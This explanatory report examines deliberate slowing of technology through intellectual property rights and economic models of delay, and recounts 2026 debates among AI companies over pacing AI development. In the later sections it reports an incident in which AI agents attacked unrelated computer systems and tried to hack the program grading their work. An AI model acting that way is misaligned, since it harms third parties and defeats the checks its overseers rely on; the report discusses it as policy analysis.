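# Slowing technological progress as a policy goal, and intellectual property as a means to it

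## What slowing a technology means, and how intellectual property works

Innovation policy is the body of laws, taxes and public spending through which governments influence how fast new technologies appear and spread. Most of it aims to speed them up. Governments pay for research, subsidize firms that do it, and grant inventors temporary monopolies. But sometimes a government wants a technology to advance more slowly. The economist Matt Clancy gives two examples in *How to Impede Technological Progress*: energy policy, much of which slows fossil-fuel technology, and states' efforts to hold back a rival's weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the most disputed case. Earlier cases include research on human embryonic stem cells and inventions the US government kept secret during the Second World War.

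Intellectual property is a set of legal rights, mainly patents, copyright and trade secrets, to exclude others from using an invention or copying a work. Lawmakers usually justify these rights as a way to encourage progress (the US Constitution lets Congress grant patents and copyrights "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts"). But because each right lets one party stop another, some people see them as a possible way to slow technology.

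### Four meanings of slowing

Slowing a technology means making its development or use proceed more slowly than it otherwise would. This can happen at several stages, and a policy that works at one stage may have no effect at the others.

A government can reduce research by withholding funding, which delays discoveries unless other funders replace the money. In August 2001, the administration of George W. Bush barred federal funding for work on new lines of human embryonic stem cells, though private, state and local funding remained legal.

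A policy can also let research continue but delay deployment. Clinical trial requirements do this, and Katja Grace (2022) notes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that many people died while Covid vaccines were in trials. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that AI policy should focus on deployment because benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. The argument is weaker for anything that can do harm before it is deployed, such as a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory.

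A product can also spread slowly after it goes on sale. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. (The figures predate today's models.) He compared this to the electrification of factories, which had to reorganize before they benefited from electric power. Governments can also slow a technology's spread through regulation. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a ceiling on a technology's scale that can rise over time and that the regulator adjusts as information comes in. Firms pay nothing below the ceiling and face an infinite penalty above it. The ceiling balances learning by scaling up, which risks irreversible harm, against learning by waiting, which delays the technology's benefits.

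Finally, delay can be relative, so that only the order in which technologies arrive matters. This idea is called differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the hypothetical example that the New World might have escaped its great epidemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), gives a real example, the deliberate advancement of low-emission energy to curb climate change. Someone who cares only about the order of arrival can speed up the safeguard without slowing anything.

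The value of a delay depends on which of these a proposal is meant to achieve. The essay *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* describes a risky technology that could arrive in 5 years or in 50. If the safeguard is equally likely to come first either way, the extra 45 years don't improve the ordering, though they might give laws and norms time to develop. If the worry is a sudden jump in capability, the technology needs to arrive in small steps that people can watch, and neither date guarantees that.

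Some doubt that anyone can hold back a single technology. In a 1955 article quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping one would require ending all technological progress. He thought military secrecy gained perhaps half a decade. Sandberg discusses a related conjecture of Bostrom's, that people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible unless research effectively ceases. Both claims are about permanent prevention, so even if they are true, it could still be possible to delay a technology by five years, which is a long time for some purposes.

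### Push, pull and their reverses

Economists sort innovation policies into two groups. Push policies lower the cost of research, usually by funding it. Pull policies raise the reward for success, for instance through a patent or a government's promise to buy the finished product. Clancy observes that each can be reversed. A government can make research more expensive, as the Bush administration did for stem cells. US authorities and universities did the same for chemistry after a fatal laboratory accident at UCLA in 2008, and safety inspections there rose from 1,100 that year to 4,500 in 2012. A government can also make success less profitable, through a carbon tax, legal liability for harm, or a ban on selling the result.

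Patents don't fit neatly into this scheme because they affect firms in opposite ways. A patent is a pull for a firm that hopes to own one, but it raises the cost of research for a firm that must pay to use someone else's, which is the opposite of a push.

### Patents, copyright and trade secrets

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process. A state grants it for a limited time in return for publication. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, the invention must be new, must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and must have a practical use. The application includes a disclosure, which describes the invention fully enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and claims, which define what the owner may forbid. A rival may learn from the disclosure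 and build something that falls outside the claims, which lawyers call inventing around the patent.

A patent normally expires 20 years after the application is filed. Under the U.S. Code's section *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*, the right begins only when the patent office issues the patent, so examination usually uses up part of the 20 years. The office must extend the term to make up for certain delays of its own. Many countries publish applications 18 months after filing, so competitors there can often study an invention before its inventor has any right to stop them from using it.

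A patent gives its owner a right to exclude others from using the invention. *The Right to Exclude Conveyed by a Patent* compares it with a landowner's right to keep others off her land. The right doesn't entitle the owner to use her own invention, which may depend on an earlier patent that belongs to somebody else. The state doesn't look for infringers, so the owner has to find them and take them to court. If she wins, the court may issue an injunction, which is an order to stop the infringing use, or award damages, which are money for the harm done. A defendant who faces only damages can continue using the invention if he pays them.

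Copyright covers texts, images, music, software and other works of authorship. It protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), known as TRIPS, excludes "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts as such" from copyright protection. So copying a competitor's code infringes copyright, but writing new code that does the same job does not. This severely limits copyright as a way to slow a technology, because it applies only where building or running the technology involves copying works, as training AI models on books and images does.

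Every country also allows some copying without permission. TRIPS limits these exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the right holder. The US rule, fair use, is unusually open-ended. In each case, judges weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. A company may therefore copy for years before it learns whether it needed permission.

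A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects it against people who obtain it dishonestly, for example by breach of contract or confidence, but not against a rival who works out the same thing independently. Protection requires no application or public disclosure and has no fixed term. Scherer (2015) explains that secrecy can slow imitators even without a patent, especially for processes that a firm uses inside its own plants. Rivals also need time to notice that an innovation is worth copying, and for products such as airliners they may have to spend as much on development as the pioneer did.

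### Rights stop at the border

There is no worldwide patent. An inventor must obtain patents country by country or through a regional office, and a US patent has "no effect in a foreign country", according to the US government's page *Is My U.S. Patent Good in Other Countries?*. Copyright arises automatically in every state that has joined the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, as WIPO's *IP and international markets* notes, but each country's courts apply their own law. TRIPS sets minimum standards for these national laws but does not merge them, so the same act of copying can be lawful in one country and an infringement in another.

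The owner of a US patent can block imports of foreign-made copies and of products made abroad by a patented process. But the patent gives her no claim against a company that develops the technology abroad and sells it there. An intellectual property right used to slow a technology therefore works only on one country's territory and market, and does not slow rivals elsewhere.

### One right, two opposite effects

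In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, the legal scholar and economist Suzanne Scotchmer (1991) observed that almost all technical progress builds on earlier inventions. The central difficulty, she argued, is that the law has to reward early innovators for the foundation they lay while leaving later ones enough reward for building on it. IPdigIT's *A primer on cumulative innovations* (2014) gives the example of the laser, which led to surgical tools, CDs and DVDs. A broad patent on the laser would make inventing the laser more attractive and inventing the CD less so.

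Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, worked both effects into one model. They begin with a single invention worth *v* to society and two firms that could look for it. Research costs a firm *c* (or nothing, if it is lucky). One firm working alone succeeds with probability *p*₁. If both try, the chance that at least one succeeds is *p*₂, which is higher than *p*₁ but less than double. Suppose one firm is already at work. A planner would want a second firm to pay for research only if its added chance of success were worth the cost:

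(*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *v* > *c*

With a patent on offer, the second firm makes a different calculation. It has an even chance of beating its rival to the prize, so it enters when

½ × *p*₂ × *v* > *c*

The second condition is easier to meet. If *p*₁ is 0.5, *p*₂ is 0.7 and the cost is $10 million, the planner wants the second firm to enter only if the invention is worth more than $50 million, but with a patent the firm enters once it is worth about $29 million. Patents here lead to at least as much research as society would want, and sometimes more. Without patents, firms that could wait and imitate do too little research.

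Bessen and Maskin then model a sequence of inventions, such as the spreadsheets VisiCalc, Lotus 1-2-3, and Excel. In this case, an imitator still takes sales from the pioneer, but it also learns the current state of the art, brings its own ideas, and makes the next step more likely. Under the same assumptions that favored patents for a single invention, a patent that blocks imitation now leaves innovation lower on average than no patent would. As the two economists state, this result depends on imitation taking time or money. If copying were instant and free, the pioneer would earn nothing, and some protection would be essential.

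*Effect of Intellectual Property Policy on the Speed of Technological Advancement* (Breslavsky, 2017) reports the opposite result from a simulation in which firms split their capital between production, their own research and adopting the technology of others. When adoption cost about three times as much as independent development, firms reached an average technology level of 24; when it cost a third as much, they reached 14. In some of the runs with cheap copying, adopters ruined every firm that did research, and progress stopped. Breslavsky calls the model a thought experiment, and several of its assumptions, including how research costs grow, are guesses. The two models differ on whether innovators can survive being copied. Strong rights tend to slow a field down if innovators can survive and the copiers also do research, while weak rights tend to slow it down if innovators cannot survive.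 Economists who have tried to measure the effect find that it differs by industry.

Stronger patents can also affect the stages of a technology differently, bringing the first version sooner but delaying improved versions. That is a bad outcome for anyone who fears the first version. Disclosure complicates the effect further, because a patent publishes the method to everyone while forbidding its use for up to 20 years.

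### Veto, price and negotiating time

When an exclusive right does slow someone down, it does so in one of three ways.

The owner may refuse permission, and a court may back the refusal with an injunction. This veto can completely stop a particular use within the country for as long as the right lasts. However, TRIPS lets a government override a patent owner's refusal by granting a compulsory license. The user must normally have tried and failed to agree on reasonable terms with the owner first, though this isn't required in a national emergency. Under a compulsory license, the owner can't block the authorized use but must be adequately paid for it.

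Most owners of intellectual property want to be paid for its use. The fee may be a lump sum or a royalty on each sale, and it slows later developers only to the extent that they cannot or will not pay it. A rich company may easily afford a fee that shuts out a university laboratory. The owner may also spend the money on more research, so a fee can shift work from one firm to another without reducing the total by much.

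Negotiating licenses takes time even when everybody is willing to deal. The developer has to find the owners, work out which rights apply, and agree terms with each. A laptop can involve hundreds of inventions, according to WIPO. If a product needed 100 licenses and each negotiation had an independent 99 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Bessen and Maskin explain that a single negotiation can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides, because the patent holder does not know how much the other firm expects to earn and may ask for too much. They cite a parallel from oil, where owners of neighboring wells can earn more by managing a field jointly. In one case, owners had fully covered only 12 of 3,000 fields with joint production agreements. This kind of delay most affects products that combine many people's rights, regardless of how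 dangerous the technology is.

### Licenses and permits

In everyday English, "license" can mean either of two kinds of permission, which this report calls a license and a permit. A license is a rights holder's permission to use protected material, often for a fee and often only for a stated purpose, place or period. A permit is a government's permission to develop or deploy a technology. A company that wants to sell a drug needs both if someone else holds the patent. The patent's owner also needs a permit, which can take so long to get that some countries extend the patent to make up for the lost time.

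A permit requirement and a patent also give the decision to different parties. A government that requires a permit can consider whether the product is safe, and can bind every developer in the country, including the inventor. As far as patent law is concerned, a patent holder can refuse to license a harmless use, license a dangerous one, and use the invention herself however she likes. Her power to refuse ends when the patent expires, even if the invention is still dangerous.

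## The case for slowing a technology on purpose

A company deciding how fast to release a product weighs its own costs and revenue, but has little reason to count the damage to people who are neither its customers nor its investors. Economists call this damage an externality. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) point out that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for the social media platforms that carry it. Companies can therefore release a technology faster than is good for everyone else.

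That alone does not justify delay, because if money can repair the damage, a tax or a lawsuit is enough, and the product can go on sale in the meantime. Delay makes more sense when nobody can undo the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once schools rely on large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text), it may be impossible to go back, even if students turn out to learn less. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to compensate.

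The argument also assumes that safeguards take time to build. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe. He adds that people who find such scenarios realistic but reject any serious restraint are, in effect, planning to die in them.

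When all of these conditions hold, a delay can be worth more than the benefits it postpones, but most products don't meet them all. A bad phone app, for example, mainly harms its users, who can delete it.

### Inventions that may be only a matter of time

The case is more urgent if dangerous technologies are bound to arrive, as Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, described earlier, implies. Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with inventions that came long after someone first imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Such examples are easy to find because people remember the ideas that worked. Sandberg grants that nobody will ever build every possible machine, but he thinks the relevant question is whether a civilization could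 get any important capability if some person or group wanted it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesized that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and some people are willing to do enormous harm.

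Nuclear weapons show how much may depend on luck. They require rare materials that a state must refine at great expense. Sandberg notes that there was no reason in advance to rule out setting off a chain reaction through a clever use of household ingredients.

Nobody has proved either claim, but if both are right, a ban can only postpone a black ball. The delay is useful if people use it to build a defense or change how the world polices dangerous acts. The stronger policing and global governance that Bostrom discussed would have dangers of their own.

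### Delaying some technologies and not others

Slowing all technology would also delay vaccines and safety equipment. Most advocates therefore propose delaying dangerous technologies while protective ones go ahead, which is the differential technological development described earlier. Sandberg lists three kinds of technology worth bringing forward: those that make the risky technology safer, such as carbon capture at power plants; those that defend against it; and substitutes that make it unnecessary. An early example of the defensive kind comes from China's Warring States period, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attack impractical.

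Selective delay sacrifices fewer benefits than a general slowdown, but it requires predicting early which technologies will be dangerous. People rarely recognize what is at stake while they still have the most influence over a technology (the Collingridge dilemma). Some technologies are also both dangerous and protective. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or help an intruder get in.

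Governments also have to be able to slow the chosen technology. In Sandberg's survey of past attempts, bans could work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority made the decision. None of the bans worked completely. AI meets these conditions only in part. Carlsmith notes that training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. But demand for AI is enormous, and governments can't easily monitor research on algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers can do more with any chips that governments fail to control.

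### Two economic models

Acemoglu and Lensman model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out badly. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has some chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive at a random time. From then on, the technology would do damage in every sector that uses it, in proportion to its capabilities. Some sectors could switch back to the old technology, but others couldn't. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

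A planner who wants the highest total output over time, net of damage, should adopt the new technology in a sector when

*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *G* is the sector's gain this year from switching, *μ* is the current probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *L* is the present value of what society loses if it does.

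Suppose, for illustration, that a sector produces $100 million a year with the old technology and $120 million with the new one, so that *G* is $20 million. Let *μ* be 10 percent, *λ* 10 percent a year and *η* 50 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.5 percent of *L*. If the discount rate is 5 percent and the old technology improves by 1 percent a year, a stuck sector gives up old output worth $2.5 billion in total. Suppose the damage also exceeds the new technology's output by $36 million a year at the start. If the new technology improves by 2 percent a year, this excess is worth another $1.2 billion. The risk then costs $18.5 million a year, less than the $20 million gain, so the sector should switch at once. If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year, the excess is worth $3.6 billion and the risk costs $30.5 million a year, so the sector should wait. After two years without a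 disaster, the probability of one has fallen and the new technology's lead has grown enough to justify the switch.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should come into use later. They argue that faster improvement raises the potential damage along with the capabilities, and makes a short delay matter less to the total value of the benefits. They also conclude that adoption should be gradual and should accelerate only once a disaster looks unlikely. Firms adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage. A tax designed for each sector would correct this. If a government can't manage that, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

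Much of this depends on three assumptions. First, in the main version of the model, the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. Where it doesn't, faster improvement can justify faster adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) note in the working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Second, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits loses only the benefits it would have had in the meantime. Third, people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. If they learn mainly by using it at scale, as Koh and Sanguanmoo allow, they learn less by waiting. Even with these assumptions, which favor delay, a permanent ban is never the best policy in the model. If no disaster occurs, every sector eventually adopts the technology.

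Extinction is harder to value than lost output. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models AI as raising economic growth but having a small probability of causing human extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman's summary of his result, whether to use AI depends heavily on how risk-averse people are and on whether there is a limit to the well-being that consumption can bring.

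The risk of extinction worth accepting for growth depends on whether well-being has an upper limit. Suppose extinction counts as 0, life at today's income counts as 6, and AI would multiply incomes by 55. If every doubling of income adds about 0.7 to well-being, life after AI counts as about 10, and the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of extinction is below 40 percent. But if well-being can never exceed 7, no amount of growth justifies a chance of extinction above about 14 percent. Today's data can't settle which assumption is right, because nobody has yet lived on such high incomes.

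Jones's model doesn't include learning about the risk over time, so it is about whether to take the gamble at all. The case for slowing also depends on the risk falling while people wait.

### How much safety a delay has to buy

Suppose a technology would bring the same benefit every year for the next 50 years, with a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that forfeits all of it. Going ahead now is worth 0.90 × 50, or 45 years of benefit on average. After a two-year delay only 48 years remain, so the chance of getting them must rise to 93.75 percent for the two options to be equal:

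0.90 × 50 = 0.9375 × 48

The delay therefore breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 6.25 percent, or by 3.75 percentage points. Over a 500-year horizon, two years are a much smaller share of the total, and a cut of about 0.36 points is enough. If *p* is the initial chance of catastrophe, *d* the length of the delay and *H* the horizon, the required cut is

(1 − *p*) × *d* / (*H* − *d*)

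The cut in risk needed to justify a delay shrinks as the initial risk grows, but it hardly varies among small risks. For a two-year delay and a 50-year horizon, it is about 2.1 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and about 4.1 points if the chance is 1 percent. The delay can't be justified in the second case, because the required cut is larger than the whole risk. Over a 500-year horizon, the same delay would have to cut a 1 percent risk by about 0.4 points, or two-fifths. Fifty years is roughly what a young adult can expect to live, while 500 years mostly concerns people who are not yet born. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about the delay if only one of them counts future generations.

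If future benefits are discounted at 2 percent a year, the break-even cut is about 3.6 points even when the benefits last forever.

The example leaves out the people who die during the delay. About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, die each year, and getting the technology sooner might have saved some of them. (The next section covers the harm from delay in full.) Carlsmith adds a 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. He supposes that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eliminate both dangers. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilization or the deaths of individuals. He thinks developers could easily reduce the risk by that much each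 year for some years, though maybe not for decades.

But according to Carlsmith, Bostrom himself argued in a 2026 paper that if only people now alive count, the best delay is a few years at most, even if the initial risk is 99 percent, because the best length depends on how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson for people who would keep AI on hold until someone formally proves it safe. He thinks the delay should end once the harm of waiting another year outweighs the safety gained.

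The example also assumes that everyone waits. If a rival carries on, the cautious party may lose its two years and reduce the risk very little. Nobody can measure either the initial 10 percent or the reduction. The calculation is most useful for getting advocates of a delay to say how much it will reduce the risk and by when.

### How the argument reached the AI companies

In 2026, many of the people building AI began to make this case. Carlsmith's essay, published that March, makes the basic argument and also questions the common view that rival developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds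 back, racing raises the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 50, and winning may not be worth that. Each side then wants to go slowly as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by breaking an agreement to go slowly. The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith admits that the reasoning fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary.

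He wants governments to have the means to slow AI down, and thinks a wiser, better coordinated world would already be using them as AI approached superintelligence. But he warns that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or let authoritarian governments catch up.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

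The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need more time, they argued, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting the pace of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may help explain why so many signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position in the terms that Carlsmith had questioned.

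In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He wrote that a pause had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the dangerous behavior researchers needed to study, so developers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

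Two developments changed Amodei's mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He believed that an extra year or two spent on getting AI systems to behave as people intend could greatly reduce the risk. He would also use the time to fix weak monitoring, study what happens inside the models and test them more thoroughly, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait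 Before AI Can Build Better AI*.

Outside evidence supports the acceleration, at least at one company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the forecast about hijacked computers is Amodei's own extrapolation from an incident that did little harm.

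OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quoted the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out in reply that Wang had not said Meta would slow down.

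On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI both published new statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so taking the time to build it carefully can make the risk very small. He proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposed a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe AI is possible.

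In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei never explains the last of these beliefs, and asked whether Amodei would support a pause that every relevant country joined. This is a fair question, because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states and leave only the other two reasons.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system, one with exactly the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Unlike Amodei's argument for going slowly, which weakens as safety research succeeds, this one would still apply after alignment had succeeded, though OpenAI would raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities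 improve. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability, partly because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

### The suspicion that incumbents gain

A slowdown may benefit whoever is already ahead. Sandberg found that established industries have often tried to hold back new competitors, frequently in the name of the public interest. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it. In the United States, the music and film industries were major supporters of bills to outlaw phonographs and video recorders.

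AI companies face the same charge. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the attack but judged Anthropic's leaders sincere. After Amodei's November essay, the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

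Amodei's essay also drew comment for its timing, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day the essay appeared, but index funds were due to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay.

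A company can believe a technology is dangerous and still profit from slowing it down. In September, Amodei himself said a benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This would help a startup that builds products on existing models, but not one that is trying to catch up with Anthropic.

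A company that slows down alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The suspicion therefore applies mainly to limits that bind the whole industry, which are also the only kind that would slow the technology much. Incumbents could gain from such limits even if the danger is real, so the objection is a stronger argument against letting them design the limits than against having any. Having a government design the limits would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would not address Le Pogam's worry about the officials.

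## The case for speed

Most opponents of slowing technology accept that some inventions are dangerous. They argue that delay harms people too, that nobody can reliably pick the right technologies to delay, and that rivals won't wait. Many also distrust the officials and companies who would control the pace.

### People who die waiting

Bostrom's urn with a black ball is a standard argument for caution, but he has since argued for moving fairly quickly. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Some people warn that everyone will die if anyone builds it, and he replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

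His simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

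But people can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait that gives people now alive the most expected years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is today's chance of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, and *m*₁ is the much lower rate afterward. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

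| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 99% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Carlsmith summarizes Bostrom's paper as finding that the best delay is a few years at most, even when the initial risk is 99 percent, but that holds only at the faster rates of safety progress. Bostrom would also do most of the waiting at the end, when researchers can study the finished system and make it safer each month. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that old, sick and poor people gain most from an early launch, so anyone who gives them extra weight should want a shorter wait.

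However, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year. The actual share, as noted earlier, is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using that figure raises the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about 11 years. The true best wait is somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's method can therefore support a long delay.

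In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their years of life and well-being. Counting future generations, as in the earlier break-even example, makes a delay much easier to justify. Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of extinction (the figure is his guess) in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks developers need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says that he left future people for later work, and that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

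Slowing the development of the most capable models also might not delay every benefit. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, notes that cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year. He wants AI companies to stop racing to build systems that improve themselves and to spend at least 75 percent of their computing power on serving businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that they now spend less than 40 percent on running their systems for any use. If existing models can find the cures, delaying more capable ones will cause fewer deaths than Bostrom's argument implies. Thayer calls curing cancer by the end of President Trump's term "very doable", but he offers little evidence, and new treatments would still need clinical trials.

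### Freedom to experiment

Bostrom's argument is about one technology with enormous promised benefits, while the case Thierer (2020) makes in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* covers nearly all technologies. Thierer defends permissionless innovation, the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first. In his view, people escaped the poverty, hunger and short lives of earlier centuries through constant trial and error, and they adapt to new inventions in the same way. He argues that slowing technological change, which he calls stasis, would hurt economic growth, health and personal freedom, and he writes that "stasis will be our ruin as a species".

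He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They must show that the harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". They should also propose a workable remedy and account for its drawbacks.

Thierer cites Google Glass, the $1,500 smart glasses that Google launched in 2013, as an example of how society copes without a ban. Privacy advocates denounced them, critics called the wearers "Glassholes", and within two years Google had stopped selling them to consumers, without any regulator having to predict their effects.

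Trial and error works well when people can survive the errors and refuse to take part. People could choose not to buy Google Glass, but the outside companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Trial and error also doesn't work if a technology's first serious failure is a catastrophe, because nobody gets to learn from it.

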